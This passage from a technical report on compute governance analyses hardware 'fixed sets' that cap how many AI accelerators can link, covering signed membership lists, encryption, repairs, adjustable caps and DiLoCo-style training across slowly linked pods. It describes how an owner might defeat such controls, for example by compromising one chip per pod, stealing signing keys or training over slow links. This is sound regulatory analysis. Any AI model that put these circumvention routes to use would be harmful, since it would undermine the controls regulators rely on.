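A chip that accepts new membership lists must also reject old ones, or an owner could restore a list that included a chip since removed. O'Gara and colleagues describe a counter for tracking licenses that would also be suitable here, because it can only increase, even if someone cuts the power. One version burns a fuse for each step, so it is practical only for rare events, such as a new license or a new membership list.

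The procedure for the 72-accelerator rack combines a signature, which proves that the authority approved the list, with fuses, which prevent even the authority from changing it. This is the most secure of these options for sales to a buyer whom the exporting government distrusts, though repairs could make it too expensive.

### Pairing on the board, in the rack or on site

A manufacturer can pair the chips when it builds a circuit board, when it assembles a rack, or after the racks reach the data center. Pairing later allows a larger pod, but more people handle the chips before they are paired.

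| Where the pairing takes place | Typical pod | Whom the regulator must trust | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board factory | 8 accelerators | The chip maker and the board factory | The pod is small for the newest models |
| Rack factory | 72 accelerators | Also the rack assembler and the companies that ship it unpaired chips | Many factories take part |
| Data center | Several racks | Also the installers, and often the buyer | The buyer has physical access to unpaired chips |

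Eight of the accelerators used in Nvidia's GB300 rack together have a little over 2 TB of fast memory. That is enough for a model with almost 2 trillion parameters at 8 bits each, but not for Lucid Computing's example of a 6-trillion-parameter model. Pairing at the board factory would keep training capacity very low but make the pods much less useful for inference.

Pairing in the rack factory fits the way Nvidia now sells its most powerful systems, but it involves many more companies. Nvidia says the supply chain for its Vera Rubin racks has more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries. Only some of these will assemble complete racks, but a regulator would still struggle to station inspectors at every one that does. The signing authority can reduce the problem by keeping its secret key in its own offices and counting the members before it signs each list. A dishonest factory then can't create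 an oversized pod. It could still divert unpaired chips, so their fast links need to stay closed.

A pod of several racks can't undergo its final test until it reaches the data center, where technicians connect the racks. The manufacturer could write the membership list earlier if it knew which racks would go together, but it would then risk finding a fault after the list had become permanent. If it waits, the buyer or its contractors may have weeks alone with unpaired chips. The authority also needs a way to deliver the signed list, and may have to do so by hand if the data center has no internet connection.

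Wherever the pairing takes place, the device key and the closed links have to be in the chip from the start. Petrie and Aarne point out a similar supply-chain gap in their own design, where an attacker could divert some accelerators before anyone adds the "guarantee processor", a second processor that enforces the rules on each chip. Building the guarantee processor into the main chip makes this harder.

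### Encrypted cluster formation

Petrie and Aarne also give a protocol for setting up encrypted links among many devices. It uses a second property of public keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with a device's public key, and only the matching secret key can decrypt it. Each node in the network is an accelerator, or a group of accelerators in one protective enclosure, with a guarantee processor that controls its links. The protocol has seven steps:

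1. The operator's software declares a map of the network, which gives each device's ID and shows which devices may send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the map and lists the nodes to which its own node needs to send data.
3. It obtains the public keys of those nodes. In one version it requests them from an outside authority, which can approve the connections and set limits on bandwidth or time. In the other version it looks them up in a table stored locally.
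4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuits that encrypt its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with the public key of each approved recipient and sends it to them.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and can check that they have approval to communicate with the sender.
7. They load the approved session keys into the circuits that decrypt their incoming data.

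A fixed set would use the local table as its permanent membership list, so the pod could start without contacting anyone. The version with an outside authority is closer to an adjustable cap, because the authority can give a different answer each time.

The protocol uses one session key per sender because AI workloads often send the same data to many recipients. A pod of 72 nodes needs 72 session keys, compared with 2,556 if every pair had its own. However, each recipient holds the keys of all the nodes that send to it, so an attacker who takes over one node can read those nodes' transmissions and send false data in their names. Petrie and Aarne suggest that nodes occasionally use their device keys to sign a record of what they have sent. A compromised recipient doesn't have the other nodes' device keys, so it could not forge their records.

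Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. Encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic, 900 GB/s, would therefore take 6.75 × 10¹³ operations per second, or about 3 percent of the chip's capacity for 8-bit arithmetic. Encrypting the traffic to the accelerator's own fast memory would take another 11 percent, which is one reason to draw the protected boundary around the whole accelerator, memory included. Dedicated circuits can do the encryption without slowing the AI model, so these percentages are rough guides to the extra power and chip area needed.

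### Why switches need identities

The accelerators in a large rack connect through switches, which are chips that forward data to its destination, rather than through a direct cable between every pair. If the accelerators encrypted everything end to end, the switches could still forward the data, but neither a switch nor a machine secretly attached to it could read the data.

Some switches process data as well as forward it. With an Nvidia technology called SHARP, a switch can add up the gradients from many accelerators and send back only the total. It can't do this with encrypted numbers, so Petrie and Aarne treat such a switch as a full node, which decrypts the data, does the calculation and encrypts the result. Because the switch could copy the decrypted data to any machine, the accelerators have to check its identity as carefully as they check one another's. The switch also has to be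 on the membership list, although it doesn't count toward the limit on accelerators.

Another reason a switch needs the list is that it cannot determine on its own how many accelerators the whole cluster contains. O'Gara and colleagues note that switches and network cards receive information only about the devices directly connected to them, and that a server's CPU is likewise limited to its local connections. Management software can count the accelerators in the whole cluster, and it would be the easiest tool for checking a cooperative owner's cluster. But O'Gara and colleagues doubt that a regulator could rely on it with an uncooperative owner, who might find cheap ways around it.

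In servers with eight Hopper accelerators (the generation that includes the H100), Nvidia already extends attestation to the four switches that connect the accelerators, so a customer has to verify the switches too.

### What current chips support

O'Gara and colleagues based their discussion of encryption on the H100, which has circuits to encrypt the PCIe traffic between an accelerator and its CPU. They judged that encrypting NVLink traffic would probably require separate circuits. Nertney and Mandakolathur confirm that NVLink traffic remains unencrypted when eight Hopper accelerators work together in Nvidia's protected mode. A fixed set of H100s would therefore lack its most important protection, the encryption of traffic between its chips.

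Blackwell chips can encrypt NVLink traffic, at least within a server. Nvidia's B200 and B300 servers support this for up to eight accelerators. According to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, NVLink on Blackwell has its own encryption circuits, which work at nearly full speed. The chips had these circuits before customers could use them. One customer had to wait for a new driver to get NVLink working in protected mode, and later confirmed that eight B200s were running with full encryption.

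VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack extends encryption to every connection across its 72 accelerators, 36 CPUs and NvLink network, and that it is the first product to do so for a whole rack. In CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, Nvidia's Dion Harris also calls it the first "trusted execution environment" on that scale, meaning a protected area whose contents the machine's operator can't read or alter. Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and other companies already have Vera Rubin racks running.

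It is less clear whether the 72-accelerator Blackwell racks have encryption. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin as supported, but support differs between machines. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms*, a guide to running protected software containers, lists the B200 but none of the Blackwell racks. It also omits the B300, although Nvidia has published tests of that chip in protected mode, so a machine missing from the guide may still have encryption.

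Those tests suggest that the protection reduces speed only slightly. Nvidia ran Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, on a B300 server with protection on and off. Protection reduced tokens per second by 1.0 to 7.5 percent, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. Nvidia attributes the loss mainly to delays in starting work on the accelerator and to slower transfers from the CPU, and doesn't mention NVLink encryption as a cause. The tests covered only inference, so the slowdown in training may be different.

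These products do not yet restrict accelerators to a fixed group. The operator chooses whether to turn on protected mode, and the software forms whatever group the customer requests, up to the supported size. With protection off, the same accelerators can join a cluster of any size. A fixed set would need encryption that nobody can turn off, a permanent membership list and a limit on every other port. A pod of several racks would also need encryption on the network between racks. Petrie and Aarne report that modern network cards, with speeds of up to 800 Gb/s, commonly have encryption circuits.

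The time needed to add the missing parts depends on whether they require new silicon. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a new hardware mechanism to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. The new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in training the most advanced models, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Firmware changes are much quicker, and Vera Rubin's existing encryption circuits make that route more plausible than it was for the H100. But a restriction added through firmware can be only as secure as the chip it runs on. Other makers' accelerators would need equivalent parts, or buyers could avoid the restriction by buying another brand.

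### Tampering and the bridge problem

Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats that Nvidia's protected mode is designed to stop. That is reasonable for a cloud customer, who mainly worries about other people's software and a dishonest technician. O'Gara and colleagues stress that most chip security protects the user, but the owner of a fixed set may be the attacker. The owner has the chips in its own building for years and may have a government's resources.

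A fixed set is especially exposed because an attacker needs to compromise only some of the chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that, with data parallelism, a few compromised devices could carry the averaged gradients between pods while every other chip still communicated at high speed only within its own pod. Requiring a license for every chip avoids this weakness, because compromising one chip doesn't unlock the others.

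Smaller pods make this weakness more expensive to exploit, and they also limit what each pod can train. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would consist of about 1,390 pods of 72. If one compromised chip per pod were enough, the attacker would have to defeat 1.4 percent of the chips, or 0.4 percent with pods of 256. If each compromised chip cost the attacker $100,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, the attack would cost about $1,400 per accelerator with pods of 72 and $390 with pods of 256. Both amounts are small compared with the price of an accelerator.

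An attack would cost even less if the attacker found a flaw in the firmware. Physical tampering takes skilled work on each device, but a software attack can be repeated on every chip with the same flaw. A stolen signing key would have a similar effect if the chips accepted new lists. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using a variety of chip designs so that one discovery doesn't affect them all. They also note that owners replace accelerators every few years, which gives manufacturers a chance to fix known weaknesses.

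Regular inspections would make physical tampering riskier. The American think tank CNAS (2024) argues that tamper-evident devices, which visibly show if someone has opened them, may be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Inspectors should then examine every chip in a few randomly chosen pods instead of picking chips at random across the data center, because every linked pod must contain at least one compromised device. If an owner had linked half of its pods, a random sample of five would have a 97 percent chance of including a linked one, although the inspectors would still have to recognize the damage.

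Where inspectors can't visit, the hardware has to respond to tampering by itself. Petrie and Aarne describe enclosures with sensors that detect an intrusion and then permanently disable the accelerator. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design than one around each chip, but a single breach exposes all the accelerators inside, and technicians can't open it to repair one. The enclosure also has to let out heat, up to 1,200 watts per chip for the B200.

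Companies have sold small security devices with such enclosures for decades. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. They still think a government could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but say the cost of doing so per device is hard to estimate. A regulator would need that estimate to judge a fixed set, because an attacker might have to pay the cost only once per pod.

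## Repairs, replacements and how permanent the pairing should be

A permanent membership list is hard to get around, but it prevents the owner from replacing a broken chip. O'Gara and colleagues note that chips and network equipment in large clusters fail often enough to need regular replacement, and that this may be a particular problem for fixed sets. The size of the problem depends on how many chips fail permanently.

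### How often accelerators fail

Most published figures are for interruptions to training, many of which end with a restart, not a new chip. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100s. GPU problems caused 58.7 percent of them, or about 246. If each of these had destroyed an accelerator, Meta would have been losing about 10 percent of the cluster's accelerators a year.

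More recent figures from Meta are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. The Llama 3 run had about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server. Faults in the GPUs' memory, circuits or temperature sensors caused 32 percent of the newer job's interruptions. If each of these faults had meant losing a GPU, the annual loss would have been 3.3 percent of GPUs, or 5.2 percent if every fault in a PCIe device had also meant losing one.

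Even these rates probably overstate the number of dead chips, because one bad machine can interrupt training many times. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted numbers to seven servers.

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) shows that a restart is often enough. The company recorded 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 B200s, and the GPU driver gave an error code for ten of them. The standard response to all ten was to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server. Some faults come back after a restart, though, and the operators had to replace some hardware.

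A range of 2 to 9 percent a year seems reasonable for planning. The low end assumes that a restart or reset fixed a good share of the GPU faults in Meta's newer job, and the high end assumes that it fixed hardly any in the Llama 3 run. Defective hardware can fail much more often. *GATE* (2025) cites a study of Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, whose 18,688 GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average before failing.

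### What a pod loses in four years

The table shows what happens to a 72-accelerator pod if nobody can replace its chips. The middle row uses the lower estimate from Meta's newer job.

| Annual loss | Chips left after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | Chance that all 72 last a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 71 | 69 | 66 | 23% |
| 3.3% | 70 | 67 | 63 | 9% |
| 9% | 66 | 60 | 49 | 0.1% |

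When a pod loses chips, it also loses their memory, which can hurt inference more than the lost computing power. Each accelerator in a GB200 rack has about 186 GB of fast memory. Lucid Computing's example model, with 6 trillion parameters, takes up 6 TB, which leaves 7.4 TB of the full rack for conversations. With 66 accelerators, 6.3 TB would be left, and with 49, only 3.1 TB. Losing about a third of the chips would therefore more than halve the number of simultaneous conversations.

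A model that needs nearly the whole pod would stop fitting as the pod lost accelerators. For example, a 12-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits needs at least 65 of the 72 accelerators just to hold its parameters. If the pod lost 2 percent of its accelerators a year, it would fall below 65 after about five years. At 9 percent a year, that would take about 13 months. The owner could then store the parameters in fewer bits, probably with some loss of quality, or switch to a smaller model.

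A chip failure can also reduce capacity for smaller models, because software often divides a model into equal parts. If each copy of a model needs eight chips, a full pod runs nine copies. If one chip fails, the pod can run only eight copies, with seven healthy chips left over.

An ordinary data center loses chips at the same rate but can regroup the ones that still work. At 9 percent annual loss, an owner of 100,000 accelerators would have about 68,600 working after four years, enough to fill 950 racks of 72. If the chips were in fixed sets, those 68,600 would be spread across 1,389 racks with about 49 in each, and hardly any racks would be complete.

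If a pod's list of approved chips is permanent, its owner also can't replace a chip that works badly. The owner could switch it off, but the pod would lose that chip's memory and computing power. In two clusters, Meta's engineers found 40 "lemon nodes", their term for servers that keep causing failures, and removing them cut the failure rate of large jobs from 14 to 4 percent (*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, 2024). Salpekar and colleagues credit part of the recent fall in GPU faults to quickly isolating malfunctioning GPUs.

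### Pairing spare chips from the start

The simplest remedy is to put extra chips in the pod before making the list permanent. Petrie and Aarne suggest this for sealed enclosures that can't be opened for repairs, and compare it to solid-state drives, which contain spare memory for the same reason. They expect it to work better in Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks, where every accelerator connects through central switches, than in Google's systems, where the chips form a grid and one failed chip disrupts the routes through it.

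If a pod lost 2 percent of its chips each year, it would need about 10 spares to have a 95 percent chance of still having 72 working chips after four years. At 9 percent it would need about 45. Some spares would also have to cover for chips that are temporarily out of service. *InfiniteHBD* (2025) reports that an average of 3.8 percent of the eight-GPU servers in a 2,880-GPU cluster were down at any time. If such faults are independent, a group of nine servers (72 GPUs) would be fully working only 70 percent of the time. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) estimates that large systems need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to handle GPU failures.

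Spare chips add to a pod's computing power for as long as they work. A pod of 117 chips can do 63 percent more training than a pod of 72, so the regulator should count spares toward the size limit unless the hardware keeps them switched off. If spares count, the owner of a 72-chip pod might plan on 62 working chips and treat the other 10 as a reserve.

Testing chips before pairing them can reduce the number of spares needed. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes training on a new type of accelerator, reports that availability rose from 86.3 percent in the first month to 98.3 percent in the last. The paper credits its fault-handling software for much of the gain, so the chips may not have improved by that much. Still, a few weeks of heavy use at the factory would expose some of the weak chips while the manufacturer can swap them freely.

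### Swapping whole boards

Technicians usually replace a board or tray, not a single chip. Nvidia's GB200 rack has 18 trays with four accelerators each. The manufacturer could pair a few extra trays with each rack, keep them in a guarded warehouse, and hand one over only when the owner returns a broken one. This arrangement requires no secret key after the sale. A thief who stole every spare could add only a few trays to each rack's approved group.

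Scrapping a whole tray whenever one chip failed would waste healthy chips. A 72-chip pod kept at full strength for four years would have about six failures at an annual failure rate of 2 percent and 26 at 9 percent. The owner would then discard up to 18 healthy accelerators in the first case and 78 in the second, which is more than the whole pod contains. Those chips could be reused in other machines only if their pairing were reversible.

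### Signed one-for-one replacement

A more economical method is to let an authority approve a new list in which one chip takes another's place. Each chip would keep the maximum pod size and the authority's public key in permanent memory, and the list itself in memory that it can rewrite. A replacement could work like this:

1. The operator reports the broken chip and gives the authority the public key of a new one.
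2. If the old chip still works, it burns a fuse that permanently closes its fast links and signs a statement that it has done so. If it is dead, the operator returns it or destroys it in front of an inspector.
3. The authority checks that the new chip is genuine and belongs to no other pod.
4. It signs a new list with a higher version number and sends it to the pod.
5. Every chip checks the signature, confirms that only one entry has changed and that the list is no longer than before, and then advances a counter so that it can't return to the old list.

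The authority would also need a registry of the chips it has retired. Ansari describes a registry that tracks each AI chip from fabrication to destruction, and compares it to the accounting that inspectors use for nuclear material.

The damage from a stolen signing key depends on which rules the chips enforce by themselves. Suppose their circuits reject any list with more than 72 accelerators and refuse a fast link to any chip that doesn't have the same list. A thief could then move chips from one pod to another, but could not create a pod of more than 72. Without the requirement for identical lists, the thief could give each chip a different list of 72 and join thousands of chips through overlapping groups. Both rules have to be in parts of the chip that updates can't change.

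This design fixes the pod's size but lets its members change. It is nearly as secure as a permanent list, because the regulator cares about how many chips work together, not which ones. An owner who falsely reported a failure would gain little, because they would get an extra chip but not a larger pod, and they could usually get extra chips by buying another pod.

The counter could use the simple version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, which burns one fuse per step. A chip with 100 fuses would have more than enough for even 26 replacements in four years, and the fuses would also limit how many changes anyone could make with a stolen key.

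Other parts of the pod, including CPUs, network cards and switches, also need replacing, and the authority has to approve those replacements too. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba that 0.057 percent of the links between network cards and switches fail each month. At that rate, a pod with 72 such links would have about one failure every two years.

Waiting for the authority need not delay repairs much. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a fleet of thousands of GPUs, reports that every repaired server must pass a test lasting 2 to 2.5 hours before it returns to work. An authority that checked requests automatically could send the new list during the test. A site with no internet connection would have to wait for someone to bring the list in person.

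### What happened with earlier locks

Lablup's cluster had a small version of this problem because its management software required a license for each GPU. After a hardware replacement, nobody renewed the licenses, so working servers could not rejoin the cluster. The training run needed 60 servers and had only three spares, and its automatic restarts failed for hours. The operators fixed this with a floating license, which limits how many GPUs are in use without tying the license to particular ones. Signed replacement would similarly keep the number fixed while the members change, but someone would still have to approve each swap promptly.

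Phone makers have used paired parts for longer. In 2016, an Apple software update disabled some iPhones in which repair shops had replaced the fingerprint sensor, which the factory had paired with the phone's security hardware. Apple soon released another update that restored the phones but not their fingerprint sensors. Oregon passed a law in 2024 that bars manufacturers from using such pairing to block working replacement parts in newly sold consumer electronics.

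The Oregon law doesn't cover data-center equipment, and it is meant to protect owners from manufacturers. A fixed set deliberately restricts the owner, so an exemption that let owners approve their own parts would defeat its purpose. The comparison does hold for the repair market. If only the chip maker can approve a replacement, it can charge whatever it likes or refuse in order to sell a new rack. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the maker to approve any genuine chip, new or used, that keeps the pod within its limit.

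### The adjustable cap

The adjustable cap gives an authority much more power than signed replacement does. O'Gara and colleagues describe it as an alternative to the fixed set. Each chip still checks the identity of other chips before exchanging data with them, and it also enforces a cap on how many chips it may communicate with or on the total bandwidth between them. Only a trusted body, such as a regulator, can authorize a change to the cap, and it can set the cap according to what the owner has permission to do. The chips check the cap periodically and restrict or shut down their links if it has fallen. They must also detect tampering and stop working if they find any.

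A company could therefore start with clusters of 72 accelerators, get permission to connect 10,000 for one training project, and return to 72 afterward. It could replace a broken chip without permission, because the cap limits how many chips are connected, not which ones.

A cap on each chip's partners does not by itself limit the size of a cluster. Engineers often average gradients around a ring, in which each chip exchanges data only with its two neighbors, so a ring of 100,000 chips would stay within a limit of 71 partners per chip. To limit the cluster's size, the chips would need to agree on one list of every chip in the cluster and check its length against the cap, much as they do in a fixed set.

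Lowering the cap is harder than raising it. Petrie and colleagues point out that an owner controls what information reaches a chip and can block an order to stop. The reliable method is to issue a permission that expires, so the owner must obtain a new one to keep the larger cluster. CNAS reports that some commercial hardware already uses expiring licenses.

An owner with a three-month permission could ignore a lower cap for up to three months, but daily permissions would be a burden for isolated data centers. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering permissions through a data diode, a device that would let data in but not out by the same route. The chip also needs a trustworthy clock, because if it counted hours of use instead, an owner could save up permitted time by leaving chips idle.

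O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether a cap or list can be remotely adjustable after manufacture without weaknesses that would let even a moderately resourced attacker get around it. An attacker could, for example, send the chips a false instruction to raise the cap. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security circuits throughout a chip, each checking for permission separately, so that disabling one would achieve little. This makes physical attacks harder but doesn't help if someone steals the authority's signing key, because the circuits would accept any permission signed with it.

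Requiring signatures from several parties, as in Petrie and Aarne's design, reduces that risk. If five of seven signers had to approve a change, a thief would need five keys, and the system would keep working if two signers disappeared. Petrie and Aarne also suggest different requirements for different changes. A one-for-one replacement might need two signatures, and a larger cluster might need five. Some changes could replace signers, so if one organization closed, the others could appoint a successor.

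The table compares the options, assuming that signed replacement uses the fixed size and identical lists described above. It omits the firmware-signing key, which is a danger to every option if updates can change the chips' basic rules.

| Option | What the owner can do | What the authority must protect after the sale | If it leaks or a thief takes it | If the authority closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
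| No replacement | Use the surviving chips | Nothing | No effect | No effect |
| Spares paired from the start | Switch to spares until they run out | Nothing | No effect | No effect |
| Swapping paired boards | Exchange broken boards | The stored boards | Pods grow by a few boards | Repairs stop |
| Signed one-for-one replacement | Replace any chip with approval | A signing key | Chips can change pods, but pods can't grow | Repairs stop |
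| Adjustable cap | Replace chips freely and apply for a larger cluster | A signing key that can raise the cap | Clusters of any size become possible | Larger clusters end when their permissions expire |

### A maximum cluster size as the default rule

A chip could stop working when its permission expires, but the authority could then shut down a hospital's or a country's computers by refusing to renew. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) makes a related objection to a "kill switch" for the whole chip, since not all threats require a complete halt and a shutdown would also disrupt other work on the same system.

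Petrie and colleagues propose a default set of rules that a chip returns to when its license or its current rules expire. They compare it to a "bill of rights" because it guarantees the owner some uses that no authority can take away. One candidate rule is a maximum cluster size. Chips could always run in a small cluster with limited outside traffic, and the owner would need a license only for anything larger.

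When an adjustable cap expires, the chips in effect fall back to their fixed set. Suppose a company has 10,000 accelerators in one cluster and the regulator declines to renew its permission. When the permission expires, the chips would close their fast links between pods, and any training run across the cluster would stop or become very slow. The links within each pod of 72 would stay open, so the company could keep serving finished models to its customers.

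Petrie and colleagues also consider letting the authority permanently approve specific workloads, such as running a particular model with its safeguards, even on clusters above the default size. Many inference companies might then never need a license. But the authority could not revoke the approval, and people may discover that a model is dangerous only long after its release.

A default rule protects the owner by guaranteeing that the chip keeps working, but that guarantee also makes the rule hard to correct. If a flaw in the size check let pods combine, an owner could let the license expire, decline every update and keep using the flawed version forever, and the authority could not disable the chip. Petrie and Aarne add that the level is difficult to choose, because a generous default leaves the authority little to regulate and a very strict one gives the owner almost no protection. A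 designer should therefore keep the default rule short and simple enough to test thoroughly before the chips leave the factory.

### Resale and later changes in policy

A permanent fixed set has to be sold as a whole. A university couldn't buy eight used accelerators from a rack of 72 and connect them to its own, and a dealer couldn't build one complete pod from two worn ones. Signed replacement would allow both if the authority also approved transfers between pods.

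The loss may be modest, because old accelerators often have little resale value. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data center with limited electricity earns more by giving its power to newer, more efficient chips. Once an old chip's electricity and cooling cost more than its output is worth, its value approaches zero. Fortune (2026) reports that the large cloud companies spread the cost of their GPUs over five or six years, but one investor argues that the chips lose their economic value in about three.

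If the cap is adjustable, a resale must also cancel the seller's permission. Otherwise a company approved for a 10,000-chip cluster could pass that approval on to a buyer who would never have received it. Permissions that expire quickly limit the problem, and the authority could also tie each one to a named owner in the registry.

The strongest argument for an adjustable cap is that policy may change. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists fixed sets among its tools for pausing AI development. It warns that better algorithms will soon make any fixed threshold on computing power out of date, and recommends that an expert panel revise the thresholds regularly. If a regulator decided in 2028 that 72 accelerators were too many, it could require new pods to be smaller but could not shrink permanent ones already in use.

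Those older pods could remain in service for a long time. The blogger Goedecke cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020.

A buyer may prefer a permanent fixed set because the limits on the machine are known at purchase and can't change later, which is also why a regulator dislikes it. A government that bought foreign accelerators with an adjustable cap would depend on the seller's government for every renewal, and might lose its large clusters in a dispute that had nothing to do with AI. Requiring signatures from several countries would ease that fear, as would a default pod size that nobody can lower.

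## Training one model across slowly linked pods

In the first section's example, adding a second pod made training about nine times slower. That estimate assumed the pods exchange the full gradient at every step. In low-communication training, the pods instead train separately for many steps, then exchange a summary of what changed, and can keep computing while the data travels. One group has trained a 72-billion-parameter model this way over internet connections slower than the 1 GB/s external limit in the Bureau of Industry and Security's example.

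Large companies also split training between sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models trained across several data centers, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines how a 10-gigawatt run could span a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. But these companies can connect their sites with dedicated fiber, so their cases are weak evidence about pods connected by a slow link. Projects that had only ordinary internet connections are better evidence.

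### How DiLoCo works

Most of those projects use a version of DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication" training), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each pod needs enough memory to train a full copy of the model. One round has five steps:

1. All pods start with the same parameters.
2. Each pod trains its copy alone for H steps, on its own share of the data.
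3. Each pod subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, which gives its accumulated change.
4. The pods average their accumulated changes.
5. Each pod applies the average to the starting parameters and begins the next round.

Suppose one parameter starts at 10, and after 100 steps it is 8 in one pod and 9 in the other. The average decrease is 1.5, so both pods restart from 8.5. In practice, DiLoCo also uses momentum, which carries over part of the previous changes, so the parameter would fall somewhat further if earlier rounds had also lowered it. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a later Google paper, reports that Douillard and colleagues found momentum gives much better models than plain averaging.

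The accumulated change contains one number per parameter, as a gradient does, so each exchange is no smaller than in data parallelism. But the pods exchange it once every H steps instead of at every step, which divides the total traffic by H.

Synchronizing less often lowers the model's quality. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that as H grows, the copies drift further apart and their average becomes a worse substitute for the update that closely linked machines would have computed. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, compares training to descending a landscape where lower ground means smaller errors. If two copies descend parallel valleys, their average may land on the higher ground between them.

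### Estimating the slowdown

A short formula estimates how much longer a run takes because of slow links:

slowdown = max(1, G / (c × B × H × t))

G is the size of the gradient in bytes, c is the compression factor, B is the link speed in bytes per second, and t is the time in seconds that one training step takes. One exchange takes G / (c × B) seconds, and the pods compute for H × t seconds between exchanges. The formula assumes that the pods keep computing during an exchange, so an exchange delays training only if it takes longer than the computing. If the pods stop and wait for each exchange, the slowdown is instead 1 + G / (c × B × H × t).

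For a model with 10 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, G is 20 GB, and with c = 2 each pod sends 10 GB. With H = 100 and t = 10 seconds, the pods compute for 1,000 seconds between exchanges. At 100 Mb/s, or 12.5 MB/s, the exchange takes 800 seconds, so it finishes while the pods are computing and adds no delay. At 1 Mb/s it takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, and training is 80 times slower than at 100 Mb/s.

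This estimate covers only time, not the loss of quality from a large H or heavy compression. It also counts each pod's data once, although averaging around a ring makes each pod send almost twice as much.

A bigger model does not need a faster link, provided it uses all its parameters for every token. Doubling the parameters doubles the gradient but also doubles the computing time per step. With 2 bytes per parameter and six operations per parameter per token, the link speed needed to hide an uncompressed exchange at every step is

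P / (3 × T) bytes per second,

where P is the number of operations a pod performs per second and T is the number of tokens it processes per step. The pods of 256 H100s in the first section perform about 10¹⁷ operations per second on 2 million tokens per step, so they would need 17 GB/s. The external limit of 1 GB/s is 17 times too slow for that. But if the pods exchanged data every 18 steps, the limit would no longer delay them, even without compression.

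Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train across slowly linked pods. DeepSeek-V3 uses only about one in 18 of its parameters for each token, so its gradient is about 18 times larger, relative to computing time, than a dense model's. The same two pods would have to train separately for about 310 steps between uncompressed exchanges. The shift to such models still helps an owner who trains in one pod.

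Adding pods also raises the required speed, because developers can't enlarge the batch forever without wasting data. Suppose 390 pods of 256 H100s share a batch of 63 million tokens, the size that Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives for DeepSeek-V3. Each pod then processes only about 160,000 tokens per step and finishes a step of the 70-billion-parameter model in two-thirds of a second. With H = 100 and c = 2, it would need a little over 1 GB/s, almost exactly the bureau's limit. A run with that many pods would have to compress its exchanges further or exchange data less often, and researchers have since improved compression a good deal.

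### From DiLoCo to INTELLECT-1

The first DiLoCo experiments used eight groups of machines and models of up to 400 million parameters. Epoch AI reports that the groups could train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of performance. *OpenDiLoCo* (July 2024), an open-source version, showed that the groups could exchange their accumulated changes as 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones without noticeably reducing performance.

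Later that year the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. The run used up to 14 servers with eight H100s each, connected over the internet, which exchanged 8-bit numbers every 100 steps. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each round of INTELLECT-1's training took about 38 minutes of computing, followed by 8.3 minutes of exchange. The accelerators sat idle during the exchange, which made the run about 22 percent longer. According to the formula, overlapping computing and exchange would have eliminated this delay.

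Streaming DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in January 2025, lets pods train and communicate at the same time. It divides the model into fragments and exchanges them one at a time, so traffic flows steadily instead of in one burst per round. A pod keeps training while a fragment is in transit, then merges the result a few steps late. Epoch AI says that this method, combined with sending values as 4-bit numbers, cuts the required bandwidth by a factor of 100 compared with ordinary data parallelism. For a fixed set, the steady flow matters as much as the smaller total, because the limit on external communication caps the rate at any moment.

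### Covenant-72B

In the largest DiLoCo-type run that Rahman found in May 2026, Lidin and colleagues trained Covenant-72B, a dense model with 72 billion parameters, on 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants could join and leave as they liked, and each contributed at least eight B200s. At most 20 participants contributed to any one round, and the average was about 17.

Its method, SparseLoCo, compresses the accumulated change far more than 8-bit or 4-bit numbers do. It splits the change into chunks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each chunk. Each of those takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a chunk takes 896 bits, which is 146 times less than sending every number at 32 bits and 73 times less than at 16 bits. The pod stores what it left out and adds most of it to the next round's change, so small but persistent corrections are eventually sent.

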